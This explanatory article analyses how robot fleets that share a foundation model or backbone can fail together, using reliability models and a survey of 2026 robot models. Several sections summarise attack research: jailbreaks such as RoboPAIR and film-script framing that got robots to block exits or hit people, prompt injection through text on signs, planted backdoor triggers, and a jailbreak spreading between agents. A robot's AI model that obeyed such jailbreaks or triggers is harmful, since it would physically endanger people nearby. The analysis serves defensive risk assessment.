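# Correlated failure in robot fleets that share one foundation model

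## What does it mean for a robot fleet to fail together?

A robot fleet is a set of robots that one operator runs or one maker maintains, usually with shared software and a shared cloud service. For decades, engineers programmed each kind of robot for a narrow job in a controlled space. Many newer robots instead use a foundation model to make decisions. This is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The same model can control any number of robots, so a weakness in it may be present in all of them. Correlated failure means that many robots fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. The cause may be an accident or an attack. One claim about attacks is that a single cleverly worded instruction, doctored image or hidden trigger could work against a whole fleet.

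### How a model drives a robot, and where an attack enters

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of these robots, divides the machine into modules for perceiving, planning, choosing actions and moving. A language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, usually does the planning. It receives sensor data and an instruction such as "clear the spill in aisle 4", and outputs a list of steps or a short program that calls ready-made motion routines. Ordinary control software then carries out the routines. A vision-language-action (VLA) model handles more of this process, turning camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Another layer of software still converts those movements into commands that the joints can physically follow.

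Robots in a fleet may all query one copy of a model, or each may run its own copy with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Robots with a language-model planner usually query one model on a central server, according to *MuTRAP* (2025), a paper on attacks against such planners. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) adds that many robot models are too large to run fully on board and depend on the cloud.

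A jailbreak is an instruction worded so that the model does what its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey and colleagues (2024) automated the search for such wordings with RoboPAIR, a program that generates and scores candidate prompts over up to ten rounds. They tried it on a self-driving language model, a wheeled research vehicle and a Unitree Go2 robot dog. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that RoboPAIR succeeded in every setting, and that the robots' actions included blocking emergency exits and deliberately colliding with people. The language models behind those robots are now old, but *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes the same weakness in robots that rejected a plainly malicious command, then complied when the researchers presented it as dialogue for a film script.

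An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that an attacker computes so that a vision model errs whenever the pattern is in the camera's view. An attacker can also use ordinary text. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), which catalogues ways to attack robots that use language models, includes an attack in which text from a sign in front of the camera enters the model's prompt and works as an instruction.

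A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the robot receives a particular input, called the trigger. It enters during training, before the robot reaches its owner. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* gives the example of a phrase, "for testing only", that an attacker has paired in the training data with instructions to suppress safe behaviour. A VLA model could inherit the pairing from its backbone, the pretrained model on which its developers built it. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) tested one in robots driven by three different language models, with ten trials of each combination of robot, model and map. The attack succeeded in all but one trial. Without the trigger, the robots frequently completed eight to ten of their ten ordinary tasks.

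### Common cause, common mode and cascade

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 identical robots, all running the same weights, and someone discovers a phrase that gets past the model's refusals on every one of them. If people then use the phrase on many of the robots, the result is a common-cause failure, meaning that several machines fail from one cause, in this case a flaw in the shared weights. The robots may fail in different ways, depending on where each one was and what its camera captured. For example, one may drive into a rack while another sets its load down in a doorway.

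If each robot stops in the same way, with its brakes on in the middle of its aisle, the failure is common-mode. The term describes how the robots fail, whatever the cause. A dirty lens might halt one robot and a lost network connection another. If a single corrupt map file halts all of them, the failure is also common-cause.

A cascading failure spreads from machine to machine. One compromised robot sends its neighbour a message, and the neighbour's model acts on it and passes it along. The attacker needs to compromise only one robot, and the operator can halt the spread by cutting the links between robots. Cutting the links does not stop a phrase that reaches each robot separately.

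Engineers do not agree on what "common-cause failure" and "common-mode failure" mean. ISO (2018), in its safety standard for road vehicles, counts a failure as common-cause only if it results directly from a single event or root cause, which excludes cascades, and treats common-mode failure as a special case of common-cause failure. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has a looser entry, *common mode failures* (2024), which allows the same mode of failure to have different causes. Another of its entries, *common mode failure* (2014), comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency and requires a single cause. A *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety* states that common-cause failure has no standard definition. The looser usage is more convenient for fleets because it separates why the robots failed from what they did.

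Common-cause failures reduce the value of redundancy, as Electropedia's entry *common cause failures* (2015) notes. ISO gives the example of two temperature sensors that check each other. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system switches to a safe state, but if both drift by a similar amount, the comparison doesn't detect the fault. Similarly, a spare robot with the same model gives the warehouse little protection against the phrase, and a second copy of the model, set to check the first, may miss an error that both copies make.

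### From software monopoly to foundation models

The idea of monoculture came to computing from farming, where a single blight can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, credits Stephanie Forrest, who presented at a workshop in Boston in 1997, as probably the first to apply the word to computers. The best-known statement of the idea is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), in which Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance had itself become a security risk. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and they pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms that had spread rapidly because they "did not have to guess much" about the next machine. They argued that redundancy protects well against random faults but poorly against a shared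 flaw, because extra computers with that flaw are no help "if an attack can reach them all". They recommended diversity, meaning more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system.

The publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, though it described the authors' conclusions as independent. The worms were real regardless of the publisher's interests, and they show how the categories combine. Each worm spread as a cascade, and it could do so because the machines shared a weakness. The parallel with robots is looser than it may look, because a worm copies itself and leaves a program running on each machine, whereas a spoken jailbreak affects the robot that hears it and has to be repeated for the next.

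Many deployed AI systems share similar or identical learned components because pretraining is expensive. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call this "foundationality" and argue that it exposes the systems to correlated failures. As evidence, they cite studies in which the same jailbreaks worked on different language models. They also see a possible benefit, since similar agents may cooperate more easily. They leave open how much diversity would be enough to prevent correlated failures, and whether a different "personality" in each agent's prompt could provide it or further training would be needed. Another survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), adds that once an attack transfers among agents, the group may be as vulnerable as a single agent.

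In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry based on the structure of the industry. Only well-resourced developers can build the most advanced models, so a small number of similar models will probably power many agents, and those agents will share security holes, biases and ways of failing. They acknowledge in a footnote that newer developers had recently produced competitive models more cheaply, which would weaken the premise. They treat the spread of an attack from agent to agent as a separate problem. Their main example is an experiment in which one adversarial image started a jailbreak that spread through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges.

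*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these to describing a fleet under one operator, because it covers organisations that control all of their own agents. It uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that one adversarial prompt or unusual case can make every agent fail at the same moment. It separates this from cascading errors and from conformity, in which agents talk one another into a mistake. Monoculture collapse can happen without any communication between agents because the weakness is in the system's specification. The paper describes a shared base model as normal, since making agents different costs money and gives up the benefits of standardisation. Buying from several suppliers may help less than it appears to, as different base models often have similar designs and overlapping training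 data.

These arguments are about software agents, and none rests on measurements of a robot fleet. Even in theory, using different models does not always prevent agents from failing together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a jailbreak of a shared model as a shock that hits every agent in a fleet at once, but it also derives a case in which agents on entirely different models fail together because they react to one another more strongly in some conditions than in others.

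### The argument in four conditions

Applied to robots, the claim that one exploit could take a whole fleet depends on four conditions:

1. The robots share a model or its ancestor.
2. An attack on one works on the others.
3. The attacker can reach many of them before a fix arrives.
4. Nothing outside the model stops the harm.

The conclusion holds only if all of these conditions are met. General warnings about foundation models mostly concern sharing and transfer. Geer and colleagues explicitly included reach by specifying that an attack must be able to get to every machine. This literature rarely discusses protection outside the model, which is understandable because chatbots have no physical safeguards such as brakes.

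Robots can share a model to different degrees. The warehouse robots have the same weights, but two fleets from different makers may share only a backbone, which each maker trained further for its own machines. An attack may or may not still work after that further training.

An attack can fail to transfer even between identical copies of a model, because a model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. *MuTRAP* describes a setup in which each robot sends the central model its own tuned prompt along with the name of the task, so two robots may word the same request differently. In *Silent Sabotage*, the only attack that failed did so because of where the robot started, even though its model was compromised. The backdoor was set to take effect after twenty steps, but the robot happened to start so close to the door that it had left the room by then. In a fleet of 1,000 robots,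 an attack that could work on any of them will still miss some on a given day because they are in different positions.

The warehouse phrase looks weakest in its reach, meaning the number of robots an attacker can deliver it to. If the attacker has to walk up to each robot and speak, they may get to only a handful before staff notice. If the robots take instructions from one scheduling service and the attacker can write to it, a single message may reach them all. The flaw in the model is the same in both cases, but the number of robots affected differs by orders of magnitude.

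The last condition is that no independent safeguard stops the model's harmful command. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* lists among its threats a planner that passes on the language model's plans without checking the requested speeds and waypoints against safe limits. Without that check, a harmful plan goes straight to the robot. Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. An independent safeguard must still work when the shared model gives a harmful command, so a no-entry zone that relies on the same model to recognise people would not qualify.

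### Stopping a fleet and steering it

How hard these conditions are to meet depends on what the attacker wants. To stop a robot, the attacker only has to keep its model from producing a usable output. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* describes one way to do this, in which crafted errors make the planner replan repeatedly. This blocks the task and may also use up the operator's cloud credits. If the whole warehouse shares one account, robots the attacker never touched could stop as well. It doesn't matter to this attacker which wrong output each model produces or what each robot was doing at the time.

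Steering requires a particular wrong movement at a moment when a person or an object is in the way. It is possible on single robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* summarises work by Jones and colleagues, who found that text attacks could make commonly used VLA models produce any action in their repertoire, often with lasting effect. But steering takes more knowledge of the target than jamming does. RoboPAIR needed a syntax checker to make sure the robot could execute the commands its prompts elicited, a step that an attacker who only wanted to jam the robot could skip. *TrapVLA* (2026), a study of backdoors, distinguishes triggers that merely make a robot fail at its task from triggers that produce a failure the attacker has chosen. It planted four such failures in a single VLA model and confirmed the effect in simulation and on real robots, but each failure had to be worked out in advance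 and trained in. Producing the same harmful result across a fleet, in a thousand different scenes, is much harder than making a thousand robots fail in some way.

Safeguards widen the gap, because most of them halt the machine in an emergency. If the warehouse phrase made all 1,000 robots drive at full speed towards the nearest person, and every robot had a working, independent brake, the brakes would defeat this steering attack and nobody would be hit. But they would also stop the whole fleet, as a stopping attack would, perhaps leaving some robots in front of an exit.

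## How does a shared model change the odds of mass failure?

Giving every robot in a fleet the same model changes how failures cluster, but it need not make any single robot less reliable or change the average number of failures. If each of the 1,000 warehouse robots has a 0.001 chance of failing in a given week, the fleet averages one failure a week whether or not the failures are connected, because the average is the sum of the individual chances.

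If the failures are independent, the weekly count stays near that average, with a standard deviation of about 1. No robots fail in 37 percent of weeks, one fails in another 37 percent, and four or more fail in only about one week in fifty. The chance of ten or more failures in one week is about 1 in 10 million. An operator with a handful of spare robots would almost never run short.

### The fraction that fails together

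Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with pumps and valves. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits each unit's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that hits every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes specific to that unit. A unit therefore fails alone with probability (1 − β)p, and the whole group fails with probability βp, in the notation of Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), a manual for the US nuclear regulator.

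With β at 0.1, each warehouse robot has a 0.0009 chance of failing by itself in a week, and all 1,000 have a 0.0001 chance of failing together. The mean is still 1 failure a week, with 0.9 from individual causes and 0.1 from the shared cause. But the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10, and a week with ten or more failures becomes about a thousand times as likely.

In an ordinary week this fleet looks slightly better than the independent one. It has no failures in 41 percent of weeks, compared with 37 percent for the independent fleet, because some of its failures are concentrated in an event that happens about once in 190 years. An operator has a 95 percent chance of not seeing that event in a decade, so a decade without it would be poor evidence that no shared cause exists.

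The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it is plausible for industrial equipment. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites earlier claims that some data support values between 0.07 and 0.4. The 37-question checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives a value between 0.005 and 0.05 for a safety system's logic units, and between 0.01 and 0.1 for its sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen note a complaint that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary. These figures describe redundant industrial devices and may not apply to robots that share a learned model.

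Even a modest correlation between failures makes a large difference to a design. Littlewood gives the example of a system that works as long as two of its three components do, and whose probability of failure must be below 0.001. If the components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of 0.018. Once designers allow for shared causes, each component realistically needs a failure probability below 0.005.

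Littlewood also doubts that a single constant β is enough, because fixing individual faults may not reduce the shared ones. If the warehouse used better batteries and cleaner lenses to halve the failures that affect single robots, each robot's weekly risk would drop from 0.001 to 0.00055. The chance of losing the whole fleet would still be 0.0001, so β would rise to 0.18. He found little hard evidence on whether this happens in practice.

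For a large fleet, the most doubtful assumption is that a shared cause always hits every unit. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick report that common-cause events in nuclear plants do not always disable all the redundant components. The model that makes this assumption is reasonably accurate in some cases for up to three or four units, but it generally overstates the risk for larger groups, and a fleet of a thousand robots is far larger.

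The binomial failure rate model, from 1977, drops this assumption. In it, shocks arrive at random, and each unit has a fixed chance of failing in a shock, independently of the others. Suppose the scheduling service occasionally sends all 1,000 robots a badly worded instruction, and each robot has a 0.2 chance of being somewhere that makes the instruction harmful. If such shocks still account for a tenth of all failures, the probability of a shock must be 0.0005 a week. The fleet then loses about 200 robots roughly once every 40 years, instead of all 1,000 once every 190 years.

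Partial shocks can still account for most of the risk. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a safety system with three channels that works as long as any one of them does. A shock has only a 0.8 percent chance of disabling all three, but shocks contribute about 17 times as much as independent failures to the chance that the system fails when needed.

### Why a small correlation matters in a large fleet

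One formula covers all of these cases. If every robot has the same chance of failing and every pair of robots has the same correlation, the variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of robots and p is the chance that any one of them fails. A single robot either fails or doesn't, which gives a variance of p(1 − p), and the variance for N independent robots is N times that. The term in square brackets accounts for robots failing together. The pairwise correlation, ρ, is 0 if one robot's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, and 1 if the two always fail together. Each robot can fail with N − 1 others.

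Because of that last factor, a correlation of 0.001, which is negligible between two robots, doubles the variance across 1,000. In the beta-factor model, ρ is almost equal to β when failures are rare, so a β of 0.1 brings the term in brackets to about 101 and the variance to about 100, which is why the standard deviation is 10.

When failures are correlated, enlarging the fleet barely reduces the variation in weekly failures relative to the mean. A fleet of 100,000 robots would average about 100 failures a week. The standard deviation would be 10 if failures were independent, but about 1,000 with a correlation of 0.1. That is ten times the mean, the same ratio as in the fleet of 1,000.

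How bad the worst week can be depends on how many robots a shared cause hits, as well as on the variance. Every fleet in the table has 1,000 robots and averages one failure a week.

| How the failures are related | Standard deviation | Weeks with no failure | Chance of ten or more | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% | 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| A tenth come from shocks that hit a fifth of the robots | 4.6 | 41% | 1 in 2,000 | practically zero |
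| A tenth come from a cause that hits every robot | 10 | 41% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All robots fail together or not at all | 32 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

### Separately built models can fail on the same inputs

An operator cannot remove the correlation just by having separate teams build separate models, even if the teams never influence each other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for critical software such as flight control, where several versions of a program run side by side so that one can cover for another.

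Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task. For any given input, θ is the proportion of those programs that fail on it, so a high θ marks a hard input. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input. Two separately built programs both fail on a particular input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

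E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The first term, p², is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, meaning that a program has a 50 percent chance of failing on each (θ = 0.5), and the rest never cause a failure. A program then fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in 40,000. They actually fail together on 1 in 400, 100 times as often. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second program has a 50 percent chance of failing too. For robots, a hard input might be a glass door or low sun on a wet floor.

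Hughes arrived at a similar model for hardware in 1987, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Littlewood explains that if one of two emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, each set of conditions causes either every pump of that type to fail or none, so a second pump adds no protection.

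Identical copies of a program, given identical inputs, are that worst case for software. If the program involves no randomness, the copies all fail on an input or all succeed. In the example with hard inputs, two copies would on average fail together on 1 input in 200. Building the second program separately would only halve that rate, to 1 in 400. Reducing it a further hundredfold, to 1 in 40,000, would require the programs to fail independently. The Knight-Leveson experiment found that 27 separately written programs did not fail independently.

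Adding more versions helps, but less than it would if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee took a distribution of θ that they considered reasonable and calculated how often a majority of versions would fail together. Keeping that chance below 1 in a billion required seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent. If a version is more likely than not to fail on a particular input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail on it too.

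Building the versions by deliberately different methods can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own measure of difficulty, because an input that defeats programs built one way may be easy for programs built another way. The chance that a program from method A and a program from method B both fail becomes

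E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method has its own 1 percent of hard inputs, again with a θ of 0.5. If only half of these overlap, joint failures fall from 1 in 400 to 1 in 800. If none overlap, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

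In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They still expect using different methods to work better than having separate teams use one method, if the programs are equally reliable on average. Otherwise, a second robot model that is very different but much worse could fail so often that the pair does worse than two models built by the better method. Diversity can also make a system less reliable when two out of three versions have to be right.

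### Same weights, different scenes

Eckhardt and Lee's equation concerns programs that receive the same input, as backup computers on an aircraft do. Robots in a warehouse mostly receive different inputs, since each has its own task and view. Littlewood and Miller showed that inputs and programs are interchangeable in the theory, so we can instead keep the program the same and let the inputs differ. The spread then depends on how much quality varies from one program to the next.

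Suppose nine in ten releases of the warehouse model give each robot a 0.0005 chance of failing in a week, and one in ten gives it a 0.0055 chance. The average over releases is still 0.001. A fleet with a bad release would have five or six failures a week instead of one every two weeks, which is a nuisance but hardly a mass failure. For most of the fleet to fail at once, the robots usually have to share inputs, such as an instruction or a map, as well as weights.

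Small differences between machines can prevent a joint failure. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. The arrangement tolerated 82 percent of software failures, because many faults appear only in a specific internal state and the two machines were not in identical states. They also cite an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who took inputs that had caused a failure, altered them slightly and ran the program again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault. When robots hear the same jailbreak in different places, its chance of working on each one could fall anywhere in that range, and an attacker would look for a jailbreak with a high chance.

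### Attackers choose the input

In these models, failures happen by chance. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution that represents normal use. p, ρ and the variance of θ are all averages over that distribution. An attacker can ignore that distribution and send only inputs that cause failures. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a program is totally unreliable if it fails on every input it receives.

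If one instruction in a trillion gets past the model's refusals, and the warehouse robots together receive a million instructions a day, such an instruction would turn up by chance about once in 2,700 years. It would add almost nothing to p, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a tester who sees about 46,000 inputs in a row without a failure can be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. But that confidence applies only to the conditions of the test, and someone who has found the instruction can use it the same day.

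A phrase that works on one robot in five causes only a partial shock, but an attacker with time to spare can discard it and keep looking for one that works on nearly all of them. Separately built models also offer less protection against an attacker than against random failures. In the earlier example, two such models both fail on 1 in 400 random inputs, but an attacker who knows which inputs are hard has a 1 in 4 chance of defeating both with a single try. Unlike an accident, an attack can also be timed for the busiest hour.

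On reach, though, the beta-factor model gives an attacker too much credit, because its shared cause hits every unit by definition.

### A fixed cost, divided over the fleet

Finding an attack costs roughly the same however many robots run the model. Suppose the search takes $200,000 in skilled work and computing. That comes to $10,000 per robot for a fleet of 20, but only $10 per robot for a fleet of 20,000.

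If an extortionist could get 50 dollars for each robot, the small fleet would bring in 1,000 dollars, leaving a heavy loss, and the large fleet would bring in a million, leaving a profit of 800,000. The attack breaks even at 4,000 robots if delivering it costs nothing. If each robot required a 60-dollar visit, the attack would lose money on a fleet of any size.

When attackers cause the failures, sharing a model may change the average number of failures. A worn bearing is no more likely to fail because thousands of other robots run the same model, but attackers have more reason to search for a jailbreak. The defender can also spread its costs over more robots, since $200,000 of security testing comes to only $10 per robot in the large fleet. A company that makes 20 robots with their own unusual model probably couldn't afford that testing. Its model might be easier to break, though fewer people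 would have a reason to try.

### When the spread matters

If each stopped robot costs the warehouse 500 dollars in lost work, and the total loss is the sum of these costs, the average loss is 500 dollars a week whether or not the failures are correlated. An operator who can afford a week of heavy losses has little reason to care how much losses vary from week to week.

Correlation can help when one failure does as much harm as many, such as when a single stopped robot is enough to block the only loading door. If 1,000 robots fail independently, at least one fails in 63 percent of weeks. If they all fail together or not at all, they block the door in only one week in a thousand.

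The spread in the number of failures matters when harm grows faster than the number of robots affected. A few technicians can restart ten robots in a morning, but with 1,000 stopped they fall days behind, orders go unfilled and customers leave. Nurses can cover for two of a hospital's medicine-delivery robots, but perhaps not for all of them. Suppose the weekly loss is $500 times the square of the number of failures. The average loss then depends on the variance, because the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean. The loss averages about $1,000 a week if failures are independent and about $51,000 if β is 0.1, although the average number of failures is one in both cases.

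## How much do today's robots share?

The warehouse robots in these examples are all assumed to have the same weights. Real robots are likely to be that similar only within one maker's product line. Robots from different makers more often share a base model or a component that each developer has trained further. Most robots at work today probably run no foundation model, although no public count confirms this.

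### From identical weights to common training data

Robots share the most when their maker installs the same model weights on every robot of one type. Agile Robots plans to release Agile ONE SN, a humanoid for research laboratories, in early 2027. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computer and software, says the robot will come preconfigured with GR00T, NVIDIA's foundation model for humanoids. The units should therefore start out alike and diverge as buyers train them further.

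Several companies can also fine-tune the same base model. The US startup Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two commercial partners that adapted its VLA model π0.6. Weave's robots fold laundry in the San Francisco area, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. The two fleets have different final weights but share a base model, which can be trained on data from the robots that use it. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data, missed grasps on Weave's robots fell by 42 percent and human interventions by half.

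Different VLA models may share only a backbone. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a comparison of backbones, reports that π0 uses PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports the same backbone for π0.5. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes another developer's model, which uses PaliGemma's successor, PaliGemma 2.

A shared backbone can strongly affect how a robot moves. In GR00T N1.7, the module that generates movements receives the camera image and the instruction only after the backbone has processed them, so it depends entirely on the backbone to match words to objects (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). NVIDIA made that backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, by further training Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the *Cosmos-Reason2-2B* model card. A robot maker that fine-tunes GR00T N1.7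 therefore adds a fourth model to a chain that already includes one from Alibaba and two from NVIDIA.

Models with different backbones can still have the same vision encoder, the component that converts an image into numbers for the language model. OpenVLA, an open research model, combines Meta's Llama 2 with two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. SigLIP, like the older CLIP, learned by matching images to captions, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. PaliGemma also uses SigLIP, with Google's language model Gemma. A copy of NVIDIA's model card for GR00T N1.7 lists SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2. The card may be partly out of date, because it also lists a separate text encoder that the newer backbone should make unnecessary. If it is right about SigLIP 2, models whose language components come from Meta, Google and Alibaba all use SigLIP or its successor.

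The loosest connection is common training data. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories' robots, and BridgeData V2 contains public recordings of a robot arm handling household objects. NVIDIA's data may now be at least as influential. NVIDIA has announced that its GR00T training set is one of the ten most-downloaded datasets ever on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Two models trained on the same recordings may learn the same mistakes, but they don't have the same weights.

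A list of components may understate how similar two models are. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compared the visual features that two VLA models computed from the same images. Although the models differed in training recipe and data, a linear formula could predict about 65 percent of the variation in one model's features from the other's. This overlap does not by itself show that an attack on one model would work on the other.

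### One planner for many makers

Robots from different makers can rely on identical weights through a shared cloud-hosted planner, even if they have no other component in common. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes such a planner, which can direct a separate action model or call the robot's own functions. Google demonstrated it on Spot, a robot dog from Boston Dynamics. Google DeepMind (2026) opened an earlier version to developers in April 2026, and that version could call any function a developer defined. All robots that use the same version of such a planner depend on one model for their plans, though not for their movements.

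In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a waitlist for access to its latest models over the internet. According to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*, each customer uploads data, fine-tunes a model on Physical Intelligence's computers and then uses it through a hosted gateway. Customers therefore share a base model and a host, but each can have its own final weights.

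### The main models in late 2026

Developers replace these components quickly. Physical Intelligence used PaliGemma for π0.5 in April 2025, but π0.7, released a year later, is built on Google's Gemma 3, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. In December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) released GR00T N1.6, which used an internal version of its Cosmos model. Four months later, NVIDIA (2026) released N1.7 with the backbone descended from Qwen.

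The next version, GR00T 2, changed the design more fundamentally. It predicts a video of the next few seconds together with the movements that would produce it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). NVIDIA calls it a world action model and built it on Cosmos, its platform for simulating the physical world.

Google's VLA models are harder to obtain than its planner. Google DeepMind built the first Gemini Robotics model on Gemini 2.0 in 2025 and announced a partnership with the humanoid maker Apptronik. GMagazine lists Gemini Robotics 2 as available only to early-access partners.

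| Model | Main pretrained parts | Access | Named users or test robots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) and its variant OpenVLA-OFT | Llama 2, SigLIP, DINOv2 | Open weights | Mostly researchers | *VLM4VLA* |
| π0 (October 2024) and π0.5 (April 2025) | PaliGemma, which contains SigLIP and Gemma | Open weights for π0 since February 2025 | Ultra; Weave for π0.5 | *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Physical Intelligence |
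| π0.7 (April 2026) | Gemma 3 | Waitlist for the company's latest models | Weave and Ultra used its predecessor, π0.6 | The Decoder, Understanding Robots |
| GR00T N1.7 (April 2026) | Cosmos-Reason2, from Qwen3-VL | Open weights, commercial licence | Tested on Unitree G1, YAM and AgiBot Genie 1 | NVIDIA |
| GR00T 2 (November 2026) | Cosmos | Weights promised for December 2026 | Foxconn, Siemens, Nexuni | Infobae |
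| Gemini Robotics (2025) and Gemini Robotics 2 (2026) | Gemini 2.0 for the first version | Early-access partners for version 2 | Apptronik | Google DeepMind, GMagazine |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026), a planner | Gemini | Public preview, hosted by Google | Demonstrated on Spot | Google, GMagazine |

It is harder to tell how much robots from Figure, Skild and Unitree share with others. Figure makes humanoids and the Helix model that runs them. According to Understanding Robots, it has so far talked only about selling the two together, so other makers cannot put its software on their robots. Skild AI is developing a general model for many kinds of robot. In a March announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said Skild uses Cosmos to generate data and NVIDIA's simulators to check the results. Neither use requires Skild's robots to run an NVIDIA model. Unitree is relevant mainly for its hardware. Its G1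 humanoid is cheap enough that many researchers and startups buy one and install their own software, so two identical G1s may run unrelated models.

### Few suppliers, and no register

The pretrained parts in the table come from four companies: Google, Meta, Alibaba and NVIDIA. Researchers choose from a similarly narrow set of backbones. *VLM4VLA* aimed to test the vision-language models that open VLA models commonly use, and took them from three families: PaliGemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Kosmos-2. *GigaBrain-0.7* compared PaliGemma 2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, two of which come from Google. The team kept PaliGemma 2 because it was the only one that ever folded a shirt successfully. Such tests could lead developers working separately to choose the same backbone.

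World action models might narrow the choice further. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* recommends NVIDIA's own Cosmos 3 as a foundation for them. If other developers follow that advice, many future robot models could be built on the same video model. NVIDIA also sells the computers, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

All of this evidence concerns models and cannot show how many robots each one controls. A backbone that appears in twenty papers may run on fewer machines than one used by a single large manufacturer. Failure-First's *Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Assessment for Shared VLM Backbones*, a self-published policy brief, argues that regulators need a register of which robots use which backbone, and notes that none exists. The brief itself mistakenly describes π0's backbone, the openly available PaliGemma, as proprietary,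 which illustrates the need for a register.

NVIDIA's licence for Cosmos-Reason2 requires anyone who distributes a product derived from the model to include the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". A customer who saw this notice on two robots could learn that they have a common ancestor. The notice wouldn't mention Qwen, the model Cosmos-Reason2 is built on, although NVIDIA names it in the model card.

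### Why makers share a model

Good training data takes a lot of labour to collect. According to Infobae, NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on 402,730 hours of video from people who wore head cameras while they worked. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 200 years of one person's labour. The company also used 23,500 hours of recordings from robots under remote human control, which is about 12 working years. A small robot maker can hardly collect that much, but it can start from somebody else's model. NVIDIA has also released 100,000 hours of the video.

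Computing may be less of an obstacle, at least for the last stage of training. NVIDIA's energy estimate for GR00T N1.7 is based on 256 processors running for 120 hours, or five days on a large but rentable cluster. The estimate excludes Alibaba and NVIDIA's earlier work on the backbone, which a company starting from nothing would have to repeat.

A shared model is also more attractive if it works on many kinds of robot. GR00T 2's training data covers several arms and robotic hands as well as the Unitree G1, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Small modules specific to each robot convert the model's general plan into motor commands. The model can also learn from human video, so a maker needs fewer recordings of its own robot. In NVIDIA's tests on one two-handed robot, the success rate rose from 50 percent with no human video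 in training to 70 percent with all the available video.

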